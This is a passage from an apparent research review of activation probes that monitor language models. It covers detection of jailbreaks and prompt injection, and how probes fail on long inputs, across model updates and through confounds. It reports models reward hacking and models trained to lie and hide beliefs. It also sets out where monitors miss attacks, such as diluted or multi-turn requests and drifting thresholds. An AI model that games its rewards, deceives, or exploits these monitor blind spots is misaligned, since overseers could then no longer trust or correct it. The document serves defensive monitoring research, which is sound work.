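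The rolling-window probe was trained without any long inputs, but on long inputs it missed only 3% of attacks and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary requests. An attention probe trained directly on long inputs missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

Multi-turn conversations were a separate problem, even though the probes' training data included them. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. Some designs missed far fewer but were unusable for other reasons. One, which took the maximum of a moving average, missed only 5% but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The thresholds were all chosen without multi-turn data, so some of these errors may come from the thresholds rather than from how the probes rank conversations.

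Attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor remain a weakness of all these designs.

The evidence that some probe designs outperform others is stronger than the evidence for which design is best. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error, and resampled the results to see how often one design beat another. The rolling-window probe beat the mean probe every time. It won only 51% of the time against a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The AlphaEvolve design also takes maxima.

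In these experiments, each long attack was one compact request surrounded by code, which suits a probe that detects a short burst of high scores. The experiments did not test harmful intent spread thinly through a long document, or any text written by the model.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Since no probe handled every shift, Kramár and colleagues combined one with a language model in a cascade. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

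- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the request as harmless
- if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the language model
- if it is at or above τ₂, treat the request as an attack

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the rolling-window probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash. A cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Passing on more requests after the best point made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right in some cases where Flash was wrong. However, the error bars overlap at most settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

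McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit on their shorter conversations. They sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. They used the median because their probes tended to underestimate the stakes, so 0.5 was not the point of greatest uncertainty. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well judging only 40% of cases this way as judging all of them.

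A cascade also depends on the configuration, because its two thresholds are tied to the scale of the probe's scores. Suppose a cascade sends a text to the language model when the mean probe scores it between −0.2 and +1. In the example above, the 100-token text scores +0.6 and goes to the language model. The 10,000-token text contains the same request but scores −0.49, so the cascade dismisses it. A stronger language model cannot fix this, because the text never reaches it. The probe's scores have to stay stable as inputs grow, or the operator has to set separate thresholds for different lengths.

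Even when a long attack reaches the second stage, it may go unnoticed there. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested safety classifiers that read text rather than activations. They placed short harmful passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 classifier setups, the share of harmful passages caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of harmless texts correctly passed fell by only about one point on average, so here too a check on false alarms would have missed most of the problem.

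To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers then filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, but from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. Length alone therefore caused some of the loss, but dilution caused more. In the six classifiers whose internals they examined, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

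Chen and colleagues also found large differences between classifiers. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost 15 points of recall, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because it often stopped giving answers in the required format. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, while the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55%. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one can help without retraining. Together with a rule for choosing the settings by input length, it improved the average result of six classifiers by 22%. But each chunk is another chance for a false alarm, so the threshold has to allow for the number of chunks.

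### Injected instructions in agents

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page for an agent to read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained such an instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it.

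The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace messages. Four system prompts, four groups of tasks and six kinds of attack gave 92 usable combinations. They trained the probe on eight of these and tested it on 16 in which the system prompt, the tasks and the attack were all absent from the training data. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test data.

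The result did not require much variety in the training data. For GLM-5.2, a probe trained on a single combination scored 0.944, compared with 0.949 for one trained on all eight. A probe on the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks. It scored 0.940 in Chinese when trained only in English, and 0.953 in English when trained only in Chinese.

These probes read one position, just before the model begins its reply, instead of combining scores from the whole text. This keeps averaging from diluting the signal, but the model's attention still has to carry information about the injected instruction to that position. Dong and colleagues' results show that the signal persists across new attacks, tasks, system prompts and languages. However, they capped the context at 32,000 tokens and discarded runs that exceeded it, so their results don't show whether the signal persists in million-token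 inputs, where simpler probes on Gemini failed.

AUROC also doesn't show whether one threshold works in all these settings, though some indirect evidence suggests it can. The researchers used the same threshold of 0.5 on six models to decide when to insert a short warning into the agent's reasoning. On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut successful attacks from 34.6% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%.

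Gao obtained much weaker results on the same benchmark when predicting whether the agent would carry out the injected instruction. This is harder than detecting that an instruction is present, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does next. Gao ran each case ten times with Qwen2.5-7B and counted a false alarm for the case if any harmless run raised an alarm. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, the actual rate was 18.7% using activations alone and 20.0% using activations and text features together. The thresholds already allowed for the repeated runs, so the excess suggests that the calibration tasks differed from the test tasks. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs but, at the 5% false-alarm limit, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction.

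Agent tests can also be too small to support a threshold. Gao's method requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence. One set of web tasks had only 23, so Gao set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

### Cheating and mistakes

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and monitoring tools, has built probes for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models reward hacked in 50–96% of runs on three agent benchmarks. The definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory.

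The researchers found the signal by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then searched for the internet text that activated it most strongly. The results included passages about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests and about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These passages differ greatly from the code examples in subject and style, which suggests that the signal is not specific to code. The search does not establish an error rate, because strong examples from a large body of text are little evidence of how often the signal appears in harmless text.

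Goodfire also states that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. Its summary of the findings doesn't specify how the new data differed from the training data, and it gives no false positive rate. Cheating is also very common in the benchmarks, which makes alarms more likely to be correct. The same error rates could make most alarms false in settings where cheating is rare.

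The third, simpler agent-related target is whether the model has made a mistake with information in its own prompt. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of words, such as a person and an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. They trained a probe to read the correct answer from the activations. When a model answered wrongly, the probe could often still recover the right word.

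A confident probe was therefore no sign that the model's answer was correct. What helped was comparing the two:

score = probe confidence × (+1 if probe and model agree, −1 if they disagree)

Across 16 models, this combined score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 AUROC. The probe's confidence by itself added only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The combined score had no clear advantage over entropy, which needs no probe and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.

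The researchers then froze the probes for six models and changed the input. On the original task, the probes' average advantage over the model's own confidence was 0.120. When the words, the filler text or the amount of interference changed, the average was 0.100, and the probe kept some advantage for every model under each change. With two changes at once, the average fell to about 0.07, and for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the probe did worse than the model's confidence. Testing one change at a time can therefore miss failures that appear when several things change at once, as they usually do in deployment.

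These figures measure the probe's advantage over the model's confidence, which can hold steady on new inputs even if both become less reliable. In separate tests, Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that when a later instruction replaced an earlier pair, probes recovered the right answer from failed trials little better than guessing among the listed words. Agents often have to track that kind of change, for example when a user corrects a file name halfway through a job. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real agent runs or on answers longer than one token.

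## Do probes survive changes to the model itself?

The tests of longer and unfamiliar inputs kept the model's weights fixed. In practice, operators compress models to save memory, customers train them further on their own data, and developers release new versions. A frozen probe then scores activations that differ from those in its training data. Compression usually does little harm to a probe's ranking of inputs, but further training often does a lot. Thresholds are more fragile than rankings and can fail even when AUROC barely changes.

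### How updates move activations

Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. The rounding errors pass into the activations, but they are small, and many cancel out when a layer adds up thousands of products. Engineers also design quantisation methods to keep the quantised model's outputs close to the original's.

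Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require the activations to stay the same. For example, an early layer could rotate its activations and a later layer could undo the rotation, leaving the output unchanged. A probe between the two layers would then receive different numbers.

Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a layer's original weights W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B. The layer then uses

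W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many, but they can still change every activation the layer produces. An operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it permanently by adding BA to W. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

### Four probes and twelve updates

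Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information in a text, and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal data came from XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

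Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data. The twelve updates were five quantisation methods, three LoRA adapters, merged versions of those adapters, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction-following, safe refusals and the removal of personal information. Duan tested 2,520 of the 2,880 possible combinations, because the rest needed quantised versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

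| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits while loading (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
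| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cut-off. For cut-offs between 0.03 and 0.07, Duan found that fewer than 7% of combinations failed after quantisation and more than 35% failed after each kind of fine-tuning. Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same probes, so the failures come from the change in the weights rather than from how the operator serves the adapter.

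The evidence is weaker for Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging. The only QLoRA adapter was trained to refuse safely, while the LoRA figures also include adapters trained for general instructions and privacy. A later test, described below, trained both kinds of adapter on the same refusal data, and LoRA did about as much damage as QLoRA.

### Which probes failed

The next table combines all twelve updates for each probe.

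| Target of the probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% |

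Privacy probes accounted for 360 of the 768 large drops, perhaps partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly changed how the model treats personal information. Duan also suggests that fine details, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, are represented along activation directions that training easily shifts. But retraining a behaviour does not always break the matching probe. The refusal probes were the most stable, even though several updates trained the models to refuse.

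A probe can become much worse as an alarm while its AUROC barely changes. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.117, so it missed nearly 12 more of every 100 high-stakes cases. This recall depends only on how many high-stakes cases score above all but the highest-scoring 1% of harmless ones. Choosing a new threshold would not recover the loss, because the measurement already holds the false positive rate at 1%.

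These recall figures are noisy. Duan used up to 1,000 examples for each target and kept 30% for testing, so each test set had at most about 150 harmless cases. At a 1% false positive rate, that allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual example can change recall substantially. The high-stakes examples also came from synthetic templates.

### When only the threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when an operator updates a model but keeps the same probe and threshold. They used 16 public updates, such as the step from a base model, which only continues text, to the version that follows instructions. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 comparisons. In each comparison, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and then applied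 it to the new one.

No AUROC changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in another. After the update from Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version, the share of harmless prompts falsely flagged rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while recall rose from 40% to 79%.

The opposite happened between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of that instruction-following model. False alarms almost disappeared, but recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Both changes resemble the uniform shift in scores from the earlier worked example, although Shire and Kim usually also had to account for a change in the spread of scores. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to target in the nine comparisons for which they report it.

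The content of the fine-tuning data mattered as well. Shire and Kim trained one LoRA adapter on general instructions and another on safety data, for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the false positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 1.6 with the general adapter and about 10 with the safety adapter. The errors were smaller after 100 steps, so a shorter fine-tune does not necessarily cause smaller errors. They trained each adapter only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

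### Why the losses in AUROC differ so much

Duan found large AUROC losses after small adapters were added, while Shire and Kim found almost none after much heavier training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) also found little change in probes' rankings. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one that followed instructions and one that had learned to reason from hundreds of thousands of examples written by a stronger model. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

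The activations had clearly moved. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° across the models. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the two classes formed round clouds, the probe would have kept 82–86% of the separation available in the reasoning models. It kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's coefficient vector, where movement doesn't affect a linear probe.

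The studies may disagree partly because their probes read activations at different positions. Duan's probes read the final token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Shire and Kim averaged over the user's text, and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares these positions for probes that detect the authorship of a text. When the model was trained further, probes from the base model lost little accuracy within the text, but the information at the answer position was reorganised.

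Shire and Kim also have some evidence of this. For one update of OLMo-2, AUROC rose by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's text and fell by 0.048 when they read only the last position. They also chose a new layer for the last-position test, so position may not be the only cause of the difference. The choice of layer matters because they normally used the one that worked best on the old model, whereas Duan's figures combine all six layers.

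### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the target state or now represents it differently. To tell which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update cut a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe that recovered 98% of the loss would reach about 0.948. If the update had erased the information, no new probe could have recovered it from the same activations.

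Further training can even make a target easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that new probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the later versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. But *Represented but misread* found that in four of its six model families, new probes at the answer position did worse on at least one set of texts after further training. Training therefore usually moves the information rather than erasing it, but some can be lost.

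### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose before testing the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the target, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements such as the distance between the average positive and negative activations. To evaluate it, Duan held out a whole group of results, such as every QLoRA update, trained the predictor on the rest, and checked how well it ranked the held-out cases by AUROC loss.

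A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. For an unseen family of updates, the predictor reached 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For an unseen model, it reached 0.67 and the table 0.64, a smaller improvement than Duan had required in advance. Duan had only two models, so the predictor had to be trained on one and tested on the other.

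An operator with limited time could use these predictions to decide which probes to test first, but a low predicted risk doesn't replace a test. Duan re-tested only the 30% of combinations with the highest predicted risk and found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with simpler orderings.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

If the signal has moved, an operator can try to move the new activations back instead of retraining the probe. Duan calls this label-free realignment. It works as follows:

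1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old model and save the activations at the probe's layer.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model and save its activations at the same layer.
3. Find a matrix A that turns each new activation into something close to the old activation for the same prompt.
4. For each new conversation, multiply the updated model's activation by A, then give the result to the old probe.

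One common way to do the third step is to choose the A that minimises

Σ_i ‖ A · h_new(x_i) − h_old(x_i) ‖²

where x_i is a prompt and h_old and h_new are its activations in the two models. No one has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless, because each old activation serves as the answer for its new counterpart.

Duan tried this on 216 combinations, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was fairly easy to meet, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to the original 0.855. Random rotations and deliberately mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models.

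Realignment does not reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map in 27 comparisons, nine of them with their own adapters, and set a target false positive rate of 1%. With an ordinary least-squares map that penalised large entries, the actual rate missed this target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13. An operator who realigns a probe must still check the false positive rate.

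Fitting a good map can also require many prompts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a similar method to transfer probes between separately trained models. In a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, increasing the alignment data from about 5,000 to 76,000 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873.

### Angles to shared examples

A different approach is to train the probe on quantities that are less likely to change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, which they call anchors. The angle between two activations u and v is

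s(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. For anchors a_1 to a_k, the probe receives the list

r(x) = [ s(h(x), h(a_1)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k)) ]

In most of the tests, h(x) joins the activations from every layer into one long list, so no one has to match one model's layers to another's. With 300 anchors, the probe always receives 300 angles, however large the model is.

A two-dimensional example shows why anchoring can help. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (1, 2) and a harmless one has (2, 1). An ordinary probe subtracts the first number from the second and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. An anchored probe uses two anchors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). It measures the angle between the activation and each anchor, then subtracts the second angle from the first. Suppose an update to the model then rotates every activation by 90°, turning (x, y) into (−y,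 x).

| | Harmful, before | Harmless, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Ordinary probe's score | +1 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Angle to first anchor | 63.4° | 26.6° | 63.4° | 26.6° |
| Angle to second anchor | 26.6° | 63.4° | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| Anchored probe's score | +36.9° | −36.9° | +36.9° | −36.9° |

After the rotation, the ordinary probe gives both requests the same score, so it no longer separates them. The angles between the requests and the anchors are unchanged because the anchors rotated too, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying every activation by the same positive number would also preserve these angles, but other changes would not. If the update doubled only the second number of each activation, the harmless request would be at 45° to both anchors and its score would rise from −36.9° to zero, the threshold.

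The example also depends on running the anchors through the new model. If the operator compared the rotated requests with the old anchors, both requests would score +90°, and the anchored probe would fail as well.

### Moving a probe to another model

Separately trained models can differ far more than two versions of one model. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have activations of the same size, the probes did no better than guessing, but anchored probes often worked. They ran the anchors through each new model but used none of its labels. They chose which existing probe to move by comparing how well the available probes worked on the other models in their collection.

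The table gives AUROC for anchored probes. The first column of results is for probes trained and tested on the same model, the second is for probes moved between models in that collection, and the last is for probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model outside the collection.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Moved within the collection | Moved to GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
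| The correct answer to a general-knowledge question (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| The correct answer to a question about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 | 0.856 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Whether the model will solve a mathematics problem | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

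Transferring probes within a model family could also save work. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. A probe transferred in the other direction performed close to chance. Probes generally transferred poorly to weak models. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B did little better than guessing, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

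The mathematics result for GPT-OSS shows the same problem more clearly. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether its solution would succeed, but the transferred probe did not detect it. Unlike the other models in the mathematics test, GPT-OSS routes each token through only some of its parts, but Bakker and Louizos cannot tell whether this caused the failure.

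The probes transferred to GPT-OSS very well for trivia but poorly for BeaverTails, so success on one target also didn't guarantee success on another. The BeaverTails result is less certain because only about 1.5% of GPT-OSS's replies were unsafe, which leaves roughly three unsafe examples in a test set of 200.

Changing the prompt hurt ordinary probes even when the model stayed the same. Bakker and Louizos removed the system instruction from their trivia questions, leaving only the question and the possible answers. Ordinary probes for the correct answer lost an average of 11.1 points of AUROC, where a point is 0.01. Anchored probes lost 8.1 points on their own model, while those transferred from another model changed by only 1.1. The transferred probes started about four points behind but ended up ahead. A probe that works on several models may rely less on quirks of one prompt, but the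 researchers treat this explanation as tentative.

### Do anchors help after an update?

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment. They trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse unsafe requests, using 256 or 512 examples. Across eight combinations of model, adapter type and amount of data, ordinary probes lost an average of 4.8 to 9.8 points, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.1 to 4.2.

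The rotation example does not explain this success, because here the researchers kept the old anchor activations. When they ran the anchors through the updated model instead, the six-layer probes often did no better and sometimes did worse. On the 3B model with 512 LoRA examples, the loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

Combining layers may account for much of the gain. On the 7B model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time lost 6.5 to 13.0 points, more than the ordinary probes, which also used one layer at a time. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of anchors from the benefit of combining layers.

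The ordinary probes' losses also cast doubt on Duan's ranking of targets. Refusal probes were the most stable in Duan's experiment, but here they lost 5 to 8 points on the same 7B model with data from the same source. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing averages with medians, since averages are more sensitive to a few badly affected layers, and part may come from the different fine-tuning data. Still, Duan's result is not enough reason for an operator to assume that a refusal probe will survive updates.

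### How far the evidence goes

All of these models are open-weight, and most have between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The prompts were far shorter than those on which simple probes failed for Gemini. Most of the probes were linear. Shire and Kim also tried a small neural network on nine of their comparisons. Its false positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, and the linear probe's did in eight, so a more flexible probe is not an obvious solution.

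Every repair also needs activations from the updated model, which customers of a closed model usually cannot get. Realignment needs the old model's activations for the same prompts as well, so the operator has to save them before losing access to the old model. The repair needs no labels, but checking recall afterwards requires labelled real cases.

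## How can one tell what a probe is really reading?

A probe can separate its training examples almost perfectly without detecting the target state. Training picks up any pattern in the activations that distinguishes positive examples from negative ones, and the two groups usually differ in several ways. If every harmful request in a training set were long and every harmless one short, a probe for length would score as well on that set as a probe for harm, but it would fail when users pasted in long harmless documents.

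Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe an image classifier whose training photos show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may label a cow on sand as a camel. They found a similar weakness in probes for truth.

### Lie detectors and the word "not"

Researchers had hoped to build a lie detector by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt one such method on LLaMA 30b, an open-weight model. They trained probes on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a subject left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

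They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On science facts, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing because about half the negated statements were true. A probe that ignored "not" would have given each negated statement the same answer as the original and scored just under 20%. Adding the original science facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%.

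The probes might have detected "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also commonly believed.

A second method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains the probe's outputs p to minimise

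[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. A probe for truth would satisfy both, but so would one that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. At the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann got this result even though they had normalised the two groups of activations to hide the difference in grammar.

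Consistency alone cannot distinguish truth from other properties, because the probabilities of "x is true and has P" and of its opposite also add up to 1 for any property P.

### Newer probes for lies and correct answers

Newer probes detect many lies that a model is prompted to tell, but do much worse on lies that come from training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour, such as a belief that the user is female. The models mentioned the belief or behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

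One probe averages its score over the whole answer. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure came from the threshold. Another probe reads the model's yes-or-no reply when someone asks whether it lied. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65, but it still scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, produced the model's hidden belief about the user's gender. This suggests that training caused the loss.

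Cooney and colleagues also question the labels in earlier tests. A model trained to state a falsehood may represent it as true or repeat it by rote. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their statements supposedly contradicted. If a probe finds no lie in such a model, the label may be wrong rather than the probe. The researchers also corrected a discrepancy in an earlier probe's threshold code. The correction reduced that probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

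Probes for correct answers have a different confound, the model's own judgement of the answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected right and wrong answers from four models and asked each model whether its answers were correct. The useful cases were those where a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

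Lu built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, fitted it on mathematics or film questions, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874 for that order. The probe followed which answers the model endorsed, even though its training labels recorded only correctness.

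Lu then separated the two influences. The part associated with the model's opinion worked on the new subject in all eight tests, while the part associated with correctness ranked answers the wrong way round. Success on a new subject is therefore weak evidence of what a probe reads, as is an anchored probe's success on a new model. Lu selected cases of confident disagreement, so the results do not show how often such probes fail in ordinary use.

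Even a perfect probe for falsehood would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results, including on sabotage, and describes a way to remove some of the context's influence. The researchers ask the model a question such as whether it responded truthfully, insert "Yes." and then "No." as its reply, and subtract one probe score from the other. If an unusual topic adds 2 to both scores, the difference stays the same. The subtraction cannot remove an influence that affects the two scores differently.

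### Crossing context with format

Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. But many benchmark questions have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do, so a probe could learn to detect the layout rather than the model's awareness.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by building all four combinations of context and format.

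| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

Devbunova used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite only the messages that suited a benchmark format. For example, a user's question about why bread rises could become a question with four options. Devbunova then removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had added by mistake. To stop the usual probe from relying on length, Devbunova also sampled chat messages to match the benchmark questions in length, which left 1,076 of each.

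The probes were linear classifiers on the activation of the prompt's last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the usual probe only on benchmark questions and casual chat messages, which differ in both format and label. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. Devbunova kept 20% of the paired data for testing.

| Share of prompts labelled "evaluation" | Usual probe | Paired probe |
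|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

These results come from layer 24, but the usual probe made the same mistake at every layer Devbunova reports, mislabelling 94.3–94.6% of the reformatted deployment prompts.

There is strong evidence that the usual probe detects format. Putting deployment messages into a benchmark layout changed its label from "deployment" to "evaluation" almost every time. When DeepSeek rewrote the same messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe labelled about 0% as evaluation, so neither formal language nor rewriting by DeepSeek explains the result. Leftover answers do not explain it either, because the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova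 removed those answers.

The 0% for casual evaluation prompts is weaker evidence, because the first line of an everyday dialogue may give a model no sign that it is being tested. Even a probe that did detect evaluation awareness might therefore label such a prompt as deployment.

### Did the paired probe learn context or source?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation. However, every deployment prompt in the experiment came from ShareGPT, and every evaluation prompt came from other sources. Rewriting changed the layout of the ShareGPT messages but was designed to preserve their content. A probe that recognised typical ShareGPT requests could therefore have produced the same results without detecting an evaluation.

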